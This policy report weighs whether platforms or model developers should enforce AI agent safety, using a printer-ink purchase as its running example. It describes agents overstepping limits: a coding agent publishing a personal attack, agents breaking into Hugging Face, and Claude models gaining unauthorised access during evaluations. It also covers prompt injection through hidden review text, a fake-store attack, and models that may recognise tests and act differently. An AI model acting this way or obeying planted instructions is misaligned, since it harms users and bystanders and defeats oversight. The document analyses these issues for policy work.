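# Should platforms or model developers enforce the safety of AI agents?

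## What an AI agent does and whose software it passes through

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps, such as clicking, sending or buying, towards a goal. A chatbot can recommend a printer cartridge, but an agent can also order it from an online shop. To do that, it works through software that other companies control: the browser that loads the shop's page, the operating system the browser runs on, the app store that may have supplied the agent, and the payment network that approves the charge. Most of those companies could stop a harmful order, and so could the company that trained the model. Lawyers, engineers and policymakers disagree about which of them should be required to do so.

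The model inside an agent is usually a language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), an agent also needs a way of breaking a large task into small ones, a memory outside the model, and tools, which are connections to websites and other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. To be included, a program had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, change things as well as read them, and adapt to new tasks.

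The model developer is the company that trains the AI model. The agent provider builds an agent around a model, which it may or may not have trained, and offers that agent to users. For example, HubSpot, which makes business software, offers agents that run only on OpenAI's models. The destination site is the website or online service where the agent acts, such as a shop. In this report, a platform is a browser, operating system, app store or payment network through which an agent reaches users, websites or money. Many writers also call destination sites platforms, but this report does not.

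### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy black printer ink for at most $40. The agent program sends this instruction to the model, along with a list of available actions and a picture or text version of the screen. The model sends back a request for an action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for companies that build agents on its Claude models, shows such a request as a few lines of structured data containing the name of an action, "left_click", and a pair of screen coordinates.

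At this point nothing has happened in the shop. The agent provider's program has to read the request, move the pointer, click, take a new screenshot and send it to the model, which then requests the next action. This repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the program reaches its limit on rounds. In other agents, the program numbers every button and link on the page, and the model outputs a number instead of coordinates.

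A provider can insert a check between the request and the click. Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, so Anthropic advises developers who want human approval to ask for it before each action runs. A program that asked for approval only once per response could place the order before the user had seen the basket.

The browser fetches the shop's page and responds to the click as the page allows. It has information that an ordinary screenshot leaves out, including the origin of each document it loads and what each part of the page can do. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port that a browser uses to tell websites apart, and the browser stops code from one origin reading another's content. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that a link can open a page and a form can submit its fields, while a plain paragraph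 can do neither, whatever its wording.

The operating system beneath the browser decides which programs may run and what they may access. If the user installed the agent from an app store, the store checked it earlier and plays no part in this order. The shop receives the order and asks for payment. Its bank sends the charge through the card network to the user's bank, which approves or declines it.

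| Layer | What it can see | What it can block | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The instruction, and the pages or screenshots that the agent program sends | Its own next step, by refusing or by asking the user first | Model developer |
| Agent program | The instruction, each action the model requests, and the result | Any action, before it runs | Agent provider |
| Browser | Addresses, origins, page structure, clicks and form entries | Opening a page, submitting a form, filling in a saved card | A browser maker such as Google or Apple; sometimes the agent provider |
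| Operating system | Which programs are running and what access they request | Access to the screen, files or other programs; the agent program itself | Apple, Google or Microsoft |
| App store | The agent's code, its description and complaints about it | Distribution and updates | Apple or Google |
| Shop | The account, the basket, the delivery address and the pattern of visits | The login, the order or the shipment | The retailer |
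| Card network and user's bank | The card, the amount and the merchant, but usually not the items | The payment | A network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the bank |

Only the model and the agent program receive the $40 limit. The browser submits a $60 order like any other form, and the bank processes it as an ordinary charge at a stationery shop. The layers that can most firmly block the purchase mostly don't have the limit unless someone passes it along, for instance in a payment token, which stands in for a card number and works only under set conditions.

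The route also varies from agent to agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works in a browser on a computer that OpenAI hosts, so the browser and operating system on the user's laptop carry the conversation but never handle the shop's page. Some agents bypass web pages and send orders straight to a shop's software, if the shop offers such a connection. A shop that wanted to treat agents differently from people would often have to guess which visitors were agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifying details that a website could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. One agent, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

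### Four ways the purchase can go wrong

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document for the company's first web-browsing agent, sorts risks into three categories by whether the user, the model or the website is at fault. The model category covers mistakes. Harm from a model pursuing something nobody asked for is worth treating as a fourth category, because the remedies differ.

An outsider can use a website to hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in a page, message or file that the agent mistakes for instructions. For example, an outsider could post a customer review of a $36 cartridge and add a line in white letters on a white background. The line could instruct AI shopping assistants to add a $200 gift card, supposedly required to complete the order, and send its code to an address below. The user would see only a short review, but the agent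 program reads the text of the page and would pass the extra line to the model.

The trick works because the model receives the user's instruction and the shop's page as one body of text or images and cannot reliably tell whose words carry authority. As Iqbal puts it, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both arrive as text. A reviewer who has no access to the user's card can therefore get at it by persuading the agent, which does have access. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. Shops have long stripped program code out of customer reviews to prevent an older version of this attack, but that filter doesn't stop instructions written in plain English, so an honest shop can serve a hostile instruction without knowing it. Such instructions can also come from advertisers and other third parties, which appear on 92% of web pages, according to a figure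 Iqbal cites.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for phrases typical of prompt injection. It mostly found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI programs off a site. The few attempts at stealing data were crude, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive also omits most social media, and according to Iqbal, hidden instructions in Reddit posts have already led agents to leak login codes and card numbers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) also found live websites containing text aimed at AI systems. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not the sort of problem engineers solve once and move on from.

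An outsider can also mislead an agent without hidden text, by setting up a fake store. Researchers built a fake Walmart store and asked Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

In cases of misuse, the user is the wrongdoer. A thief with a list of stolen card numbers could tell an agent to order ink with each in turn until one goes through. Asking the user to confirm the purchase won't stop this, because the thief will say yes. The model can refuse. Operator declined when testers asked it to order a regulated chemical for delivery to a home address, and it refused 97% of the harmful agent tasks in OpenAI's internal test. But an order for ink doesn't look suspicious the way an order for a regulated chemical does, so the model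 would have to notice the string of failed cards. The user's bank, the shop and the card network are better placed to recognise that pattern.

An agent can also make mistakes when nobody intends harm. It might order the cartridge for a neighbouring printer model, or find one at $38 and overlook $9 of postage. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI soon replaced that January 2025 model, so the counts are a poor guide to how often agents err today, but the kinds of error are still instructive. Most were small slips that the user would have caught if asked, and the main remedy was to have the agent ask for confirmation before consequential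 actions, which OpenAI estimated cut the risk by about 90%. The newer model that OpenAI (2025) put into Operator that May asked for confirmation in every financial transaction in the test set.

The remaining kind of harm is harder to define. If every suitable cartridge costs $44, an agent trying to stay under the user's $40 limit might open a store credit account in the user's name to get a new-customer discount, sign up for monthly deliveries at a lower price, or threaten the shop with a bad review. The user would get the ink for under $40, but in a way they didn't want. Kolt traces such results to incomplete goals, because a system that optimises what its user specified can sacrifice things the user cared about but forgot to mention.

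Two incidents from 2026 show this in practice. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay it, and after the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In the other incident, a coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had given it wide freedom to write and post, and had not read the piece before it was published.

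The Davos case could pass for a mistake about delegation, the user's grant of authority to an agent to act for them within stated limits, because the user did authorise the agent to get him in. The published attack is much harder to explain as a clumsy attempt to follow an instruction. The boundary between mistakes about delegation and failures of the model is blurry, but it matters because a confirmation request that depends on the model's training is least reliable when the model is the source of the trouble. A check in the agent program, the browser or the bank does not depend on the model requesting confirmation.

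### When one company owns several layers

One company can occupy several rows of the table. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safeguards in the model or agent program from infrastructure outside them. This distinction is clear as engineering, but it doesn't reliably separate companies. Google develops the Gemini models, makes the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, and runs the Google Play app store. It designed the controls for Chrome's own agent to build on the protections already in Gemini. A user could buy the ink with a Google agent, on a Google model, in a Google browser, on a Google phone, and the order would reach another company's software only at the shop and the bank.

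OpenAI controls a smaller part of the process, with its own models, agents and browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Perplexity has its own browser and agent, and most agent providers have less. Outside the large AI companies and the Chinese developers, nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A small provider therefore typically rents its model from one company and reaches the shop through other companies' software. It answers to the user for the purchase but controls only the middle of the process. Staufer and colleagues warn that when control is divided this way, no single company is clearly accountable.

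A California statute, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. Yao notes that this leaves open how to divide responsibility among these parties. The words "developed, modified or used" also may not cover a browser maker or card network that only carried the agent's action. Who should have the duty to prevent the gift card, the stolen card numbers, the wrong cartridge and the unwanted subscription, and should it be the same company each time?

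## The case for making platforms the enforcers

One answer is to make platforms enforce agent safety, even though they neither built the agent nor gave it the task. The law already treats accountants and lawyers similarly, since they can be liable for their clients' frauds. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when it makes sense to hold people responsible for misconduct that was mainly someone else's but that they could have prevented. He was considering people who can stop a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by declining to sign the accounts. Legal scholars usually call them gatekeepers, but "third-party enforcers" is clearer because EU competition law uses "gatekeeper" for something else.

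Kraakman set four conditions for relying on a third party to prevent misconduct. Penalties on wrongdoers must be failing to deter serious misconduct. The third party must not already have enough reason to step in. It must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or what alternatives they have. And the law must be able to get it to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

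### Kraakman's conditions applied to platforms

Penalties do little against an outsider who hides instructions in a product review, because that person may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money to pay damages. *Foundations For Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) treats this problem as a large part of the economic case for holding platforms liable. The paper is mainly about social networks and online marketplaces, so its reasoning applies to browsers and card networks only by analogy. Penalising the agent is no use either. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that software does not worry about fines or prison as a human agent would.

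The need for a third party is weaker for ordinary mistakes, unless the agent's provider is a start-up that couldn't cover a large loss. If an agent buys the wrong cartridge, the user knows which company provided the agent and can complain or sue.

The rest of Kraakman's test comes out differently for each platform:

| Platform | Its own reasons to act | How an agent can avoid it | What it can detect cheaply |
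|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Users may leave an unsafe browser, but the browser maker doesn't bear their losses | Use another browser, or send orders straight to a shop's software | A known malicious address, or a form about to send card details to an unfamiliar origin |
| Operating system | Much the same as a browser's | Run on a hosted computer | A program reading the screen or another program's files |
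| App store | It wants a trustworthy store, but may earn commission on what apps sell | Hard on most iPhones, easy on a laptop | Known malware and false descriptions, but not the pages an agent will meet later |
| Payment network | Its member banks already lose money to card fraud | Pay another way, or do harm that involves no payment | A run of failed cards or an unusual amount, but usually not the items |

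The payment network looks like the best enforcer against stolen cards, but a new duty might add little because the banks already have money at stake. A browser maker has less to lose from a fraudulent order, so a duty could change its behaviour more.

A serious weakness of platform enforcement is that agents can bypass the platform. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a similar problem at the New York Stock Exchange. In the early 1900s, the exchange handled only a fraction of the share trading even in New York, because most deals took place in brokers' offices, in coffee houses and on the street. A broker expelled from the exchange could keep trading nearby. Federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983. Browsers and app stores have the same problem with coverage, the share of agents' actions that pass through a given platform. For instance, an agent that runs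 on its provider's computers bypasses the user's browser.

Gaps in coverage matter more when the attacker can choose the browser. A thief testing stolen cards will use whichever browser and agent allow it. But someone who plants instructions for agents in a review can't choose the victim's browser, so even a browser with half the market could protect its own users from that attack.

### The cheapest cost avoider

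If several companies could prevent the same harm, the law needs a way to choose among them. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That is usually the wrongdoer. As Spier and Van Loo note, a malicious person can refrain from uploading something harmful at no cost, whereas a company has to pay for staff and software to find it. When the law can't reach the wrongdoer, the question becomes who else should be liable.

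Suppose hijacked shopping agents cost users $10 million a year. The model's developer could halve that by spending $8 million a year on extra training. A browser maker could halve it for $2 million by making agents ask the user before they enter a saved card on an unfamiliar site. Either measure would prevent $5 million of harm, so the browser maker's would produce a net gain of $3 million and the developer's a net loss of $3 million.

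Now suppose the law makes the developer pay for all the harm. If it does nothing, it pays $10 million in damages. If it acts, it pays $8 million for training and $5 million for the remaining harm, a total of $13 million. It will therefore do nothing, and the hijackings will continue as before, though the victims will be compensated. A browser maker with the same liability would act, because acting would reduce its total cost from $10 million to $7 million.

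If the browser maker bears none of the loss, the measure still costs it $2 million but saves it nothing. It then has no direct financial reason to act, even though everyone together would be better off. The measure would pay for itself only if the browser maker bore at least 40% of the loss. Fear of losing customers might give it some reason to act, and Spier and Van Loo accept that platforms have some incentive to protect their own users. But they argue that most users can't tell how safe a service is, and that bystanders aren't customers who can take their business elsewhere. For example, the software maintainer whom a coding agent attacked in print could not have protected himself by switching browsers.

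A duty on the developer could still lead to the cheaper fix if the two companies can make a deal. The developer could pay the browser maker $3 million to install the measure. The developer's total bill would fall from $10 million to $8 million, and the browser maker would make a $1 million profit. This follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument that whom the law makes liable matters less when the parties can bargain easily. Such a deal is easy to imagine between Google's Gemini and Chrome teams, but harder among dozens of agent providers and several browser makers, because each provider would gain by letting another one pay.

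Strict liability and negligence rules both give the browser maker a reason to install the $2 million measure, but they differ in who pays for the remaining $5 million of harm. Under strict liability, the browser maker pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so if it installs the measure, the remaining loss falls on users or another company.

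### What the model cannot see

Preventing harm is harder for a developer than for a platform, partly because the model often lacks the information it would need. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing emails, which lure people to a harmful page or attachment. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, with nothing malicious in its wording. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees when it writes the email, so the model could refuse to write every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

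Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a model often lacks the information needed to identify misuse. It may be given an essay question without any sign that the question is somebody's homework. Someone spreading disinformation can ask it for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

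Older kinds of safety engineering also support making platforms the enforcers. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person. In the factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance begins. Choosing between these safeguards requires knowing where the robot will be used.

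For agents, the argument is strong in the case of a thief with a list of stolen cards, whom the bank is better placed to recognise. It is much weaker for mistakes such as overspending, because the platform usually doesn't know the user's limit. An agent's model also has more context than a chatbot did in 2024, because it opens pages and receives the results of its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, has replied that safety is sometimes a property of the model.

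Defences outside the model are not always on a platform. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring any company that hosts a model, which is often its developer, to monitor and report misuse. They argue that reviewing an account that has made hundreds of requests is easier than judging each request as it arrives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they still held that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, and added that giving a model enough personal information to judge a user's intentions would itself create security risks.

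### Controls that already exist

Desai and Riedl build much of their case on the fact that an agent can't complete a purchase unless other companies' software accepts it. Programs exchange information through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what a request must contain and what will come back. A shop's API might require a product number, a delivery address, card details and proof of the buyer's identity. The shop's software then contacts the bank's software, and either one can stop the purchase by returning an error.

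Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who asks an agent to buy works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a book listed at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. (A book about flies reached about that price on Amazon in 2011.) The agent orders it, the bank declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that the order failed. Similarly, an agent trying to phone in a bomb threat would need an account with a calling service, and the common ones require customers to verify their identity. If one company's agents caused too many returns or chargebacks (card payments reversed after a dispute), shops and banks could refuse to deal with them.

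The controls in these examples are real, but they are coarse. A credit limit that blocks the purchase of a $24 million book will still allow a $60 cartridge. Desai and Riedl themselves cite a *Washington Post* columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Many of the controls also belong to shops and other destination sites, so they only indirectly support placing a duty on browsers or operating systems. And an agent that can operate the mouse and keyboard, or run operating system commands, can get around some API limits.

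Desai and Riedl think that existing controls, together with better training of models, can handle most of the risk, and they don't ask for a new duty on platforms. They call training a strong and under-recognised barrier in its own right. The case for platform enforcement draws on their observation that some of the tools for refusing an agent already exist, which should make a duty easier to meet.

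### Companies that already police others

Regulators have already ordered large companies to supervise smaller ones. Of Van Loo's examples, Amazon's app store is the most similar to the case of AI agents. Outside developers made the games, designed the screens and set the prices of in-game purchases, and Amazon kept 30% of each payment. For many months, a child could buy something in a game by pressing one button, without further approval. Amazon then required a password, but only for purchases above $20, so children could still run up large bills through smaller purchases. The US Federal Trade Commission held Amazon responsible, and a federal court agreed that Amazon's warning about in-game purchases was not conspicuous enough. An agent that needs approval only above a fixed price could run up a bill in the same way.

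Banks have faced stricter orders. In 2012 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Capital One $25 million because an outside call centre had misled its cardholders, although the bureau found nothing wrong with the bank's script. It also barred Capital One from recovering the money from anyone else, which gave the bank a reason to supervise its contractors properly.

This approach appeals to regulators partly because their own staff is limited. Goldman Sachs alone had about 950 compliance staff in 2016, while the bureau had 416 people to examine it and many other large banks. A company that polices its business partners also knows them already and can threaten to stop working with them. An app store has this power over agent providers that depend on it. But a browser maker may have no contract with the provider whose agent runs in its browser and no right to inspect that provider's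 records, so the banking model would fit browser makers less well.

A supervised firm may also comply only when it knows it is being checked. Citibank reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls, but the telemarketing firm knew which calls the bank would check and used a misleading script on the others. The bureau fined Citibank $35 million. An agent provider that knew how an app store tested agents could likewise build an agent that behaved well only during the test. Van Loo stops short of endorsing the approach, which he considers too new and too little studied.

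### The practical advantages of a platform rule

A platform can apply one rule to every agent that passes through it, whichever model the agent uses. For example, a browser can require the user's approval before filling in a saved card on an unfamiliar site, whether the agent is built on Claude or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't restore safety training that someone has removed from a downloaded copy. The advantage is smaller for other agents, because most smaller providers outside China build on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and rules set by the developers of those three models would reach the providers' agents too.

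Platforms can also act quickly. A browser maker can send its users an update, or add an address to a blocklist, without waiting for anyone to retrain a model. Developers can act quickly too if they run the model on their own computers, by changing the filters around it or closing a customer's account.

A platform can also cut off one agent without affecting others that use the same model. An app store can withdraw a single app, and a payment network can cancel one agent's payment tokens. This only works if the platform knows which agent it is dealing with. An app store does, but a browser or a card network may be unable to tell an agent from a person.

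### From "can prevent" to "should have to"

A platform's ability to prevent a harm doesn't settle whether the law should require it to. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, argues that a duty on third parties is justified only if, together with the liability of the individuals and companies directly involved, it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives. That depends on many conditions that are hard to establish.

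A browser maker that is liable for hijackings but not for lost purchases may install a safety measure that does more harm than good. Suppose the $2 million measure in the invented example also blocks honest purchases, at a loss of $4 million a year to users and shops. The full cost is then $6 million, to prevent $5 million of harm. But the browser maker itself would pay $10 million without the measure and $7 million with it, so it will install the measure unless enough annoyed users leave.

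*Why there is no due process online* (2019) describes the same imbalance in the removal of online posts, where regulators give companies strong incentives to catch bad speech but no equal incentive to spare good speech. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher rejects strict liability for firms that check whether companies comply with AI laws, partly because she expects those firms would respond with excessive monitoring. They do a different job from a browser but have much the same incentive to be overcautious.

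Spier and Van Loo reply that these side effects should influence the standard of liability and the size of damages but don't justify complete immunity. They would judge a platform by what it could do at a reasonable cost, whatever it has done in the past. Otherwise a browser maker could defend itself by saying it had never screened agents. For harms that a platform would struggle to detect by itself, they suggest a duty that begins when the platform is notified, as in US copyright law. An app store, for instance, might have to suspend an agent once a researcher had shown that a line in a product review could make it send gift-card codes to a stranger. This would protect later shoppers, but not the first victim.

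A new duty can also weaken existing ones. Van Loo cites evidence that government agencies with overlapping responsibilities are less likely to act, partly because each is under less pressure, and he expects companies to have the same problem. If browser makers had to stop hijackings, a model developer might spend less on training its models to resist them. The law would have to keep developers partly liable to prevent that.

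The case for a platform duty is therefore much stronger for hijacking and stolen cards than for an agent's own mistakes. If a browser maker had to pay when an agent bought the wrong cartridges, it could protect itself by interrupting the user at every purchase or by demanding to see the user's instructions to the agent. Those instructions would show it what a rival agent's customers wanted to buy, which is a problem for competition if the browser maker also offers its own agent.

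## The case for keeping the duty on model developers

The model already receives the user's instructions, so its developer can make an agent more careful with money without any browser maker learning what a rival's customers want to buy. Some bad behaviour also comes from the model itself and will occur whichever browser or shop the agent uses.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts that many safety measures belong in the product or in the setting where people use it. He objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim that safety is not a property of the model, because some measures make sense at the model level, and he thinks it takes skill to choose the right place for each. The clearest candidates for model-level measures are cases where the model has the relevant information and still makes a bad choice. For example, an agent that opens a store credit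 account to save its user $4 has received the user's request, the application form and the terms, while the browser has only the completed form.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other lawyers propose that developers build agents that refuse illegal acts in high-stakes settings, even when those acts would help the people they work for. They have in mind agents that do computer work as well as a human expert, which are more capable than an ink-buying assistant. People already use computers to commit crimes, and a more capable agent could carry out more of the crime itself. The threat of prison doesn't deter software, so developers have to design the restraint into it.

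According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal by O'Keefe and his co-authors relies on AI systems' ability to reason about laws written in ordinary language. A developer would not have to translate every statute into code, because the agent could find the law that applies and ask for help in hard cases. The proposal would also place legal duties on the agent itself, without necessarily making it a legal person like a company.

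A law-following agent should refuse to try a list of stolen card numbers, however firmly the thief insists, but it can do so only if it realises they are stolen. The first card looks like any customer's card. After six declined cards in six names, the agent has good evidence, because it receives the result of each attempt. A thief could hide the pattern by starting a new session for each card, and then only the agent provider, the shop or the card network could spot it. Training an agent to obey the law changes how it acts on the evidence it has but doesn't give it more evidence.

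Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal half of the proposal workable, since legal systems already recognise some entities that have duties without full personhood. She is more worried about the technical half, because an agent might obey the law under evaluation and break it once supervision weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues call their own account "only a first step".

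### Influence that the user cannot see

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as estate agents, and calls the person they act for the principal. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that this leaves out the companies that design, build and market an AI agent and keep influencing it while it acts in the user's name. She calls them "shadow principals" and describes their influence as persistent and extensive, though hidden and incomplete.

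Suppose an agent provider earns a commission from one stationery chain. The provider gives the agent standing instructions, which the user never sees, to search that chain first. The user asks for ink under $40, gets it for $39 and never learns that another shop had it for $33. The browser loaded a genuine shop's site and the bank approved an honest charge, so neither has a reason to step in. A duty on whoever configured the agent could cover this harm. Lee would adapt existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to take account of agent providers.

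However, Lee's "developers" include agent providers, and in this example the provider wrote the instructions. It may have rented the model from a company that knew nothing about the commission. Lee's argument therefore supports a duty on whoever shaped the agent, who is only sometimes the model developer. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used "shadow principals" more broadly, to cover platform providers and advertisers too. In their usage, a browser maker that earned commission from shops could also be a shadow principal.

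### Changing what a model tends to do

A model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In one common kind of training, the developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the results and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the developer gives lower scores when the model opens accounts nobody asked for, the model should open fewer of them in every product that uses it.

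A browser maker can block the credit application, but it can't change the weights of someone else's model. The agent may then try the monthly subscription instead, because it still tends to lower the price by any available means. When OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator, the new one asked for confirmation in every test purchase, and no shop or bank had to change its software.

Suppose agents open 1,000 unwanted accounts a month. A browser that handles half of these attempts and blocks 90% of those it handles would prevent 450. Training that halves the number of attempts would prevent 500, whichever browser the agents use. With both measures, training would leave 500 attempts and the browser would block 225 of the 250 it handled, so 275 accounts would still open. This assumes that the remaining attempts are no harder for the browser to recognise. The browser's check is therefore worth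 having even in an example that favours putting the duty on developers.

Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If he is right, changing an agent's tendencies beforehand is better than relying on catching each bad action.

But the developer is not quite the only one who can change these tendencies. An agent provider can influence them with standing instructions, and some developers let customers train a copy of the model further. Training has also made models more resistant to prompt injection, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and some attacks still work.

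### Testing before release

A developer can test and retrain a model before customers use it. For example, it can have the model shop in a mock store, count the wrong orders, retrain the model and repeat the test without risking anyone's money. It can also test the model without the filters that will surround the finished product. An app store usually receives the agent only after most of this work is over, and a browser maker may not encounter it until a user starts browsing with it.

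Outside groups can test a model before its release if the developer gives them access. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic.

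That mainly tested what the model could do. Whether it would open a credit account without permission is a separate question, and harder to test if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Citibank had a similar problem with the telemarketers who behaved well on the calls they knew the bank would review.

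### Harm before any consumer platform is involved

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an online service for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An app store would therefore have had nothing to review, and no customer had installed anything.

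Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. An outside partner had built all four evaluations, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Developers may therefore need to share the duty of enforcing safety with the contractors who run their tests.

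The duty here is more like running a laboratory safely than making a safe product, because it means isolating experiments and monitoring them. Hugging Face had its own reasons to protect its systems, as does any company an escaped agent might attack, but none of these companies chose to run the experiment. The developer can also stop the experiment, while each potential victim can protect only itself.

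The same reasoning applies to some agents in ordinary use. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should have proof that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before entrusting them with power. An agent working inside a tax office's own computer system might never use an app store or a payment network that could check its conduct.

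### Where the law now puts the duty

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two legal grounds, both much older than AI agents. These are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

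The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This argument is close to Calabresi's reasoning about the cheapest cost avoider, and it treats the developer as the company best placed to avoid the harm. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to safeguards OpenAI has strengthened since July. The court has not yet ruled.

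The penalties could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state is also seeking orders to change OpenAI's practices and any profits from the alleged violations. These might matter more to the company than the penalties.

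Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Foreseeability also matters in negligence cases, where a developer might say that nobody could have predicted exactly how its agent would cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, which is about personal injury, argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they accepted that excuse merely because the chain of events was novel or obscure.

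Three statutes also put duties directly on model developers:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
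| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same companies | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission gained power to fine developers in August 2026 | All developers of such models on the EU market; extra duties for the most powerful, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

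None of these laws gives a company a duty because it runs a browser or a card network. But they do little to protect the ink buyer. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The extra EU duties also address large-scale harm. A shopper who loses $200 to a hijacked agent would have to rely on ordinary consumer, contract or payment law.

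The statutes also differ on unreleased models. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they will manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An internal prototype can therefore fall outside the EU rules while only its developer can control it.

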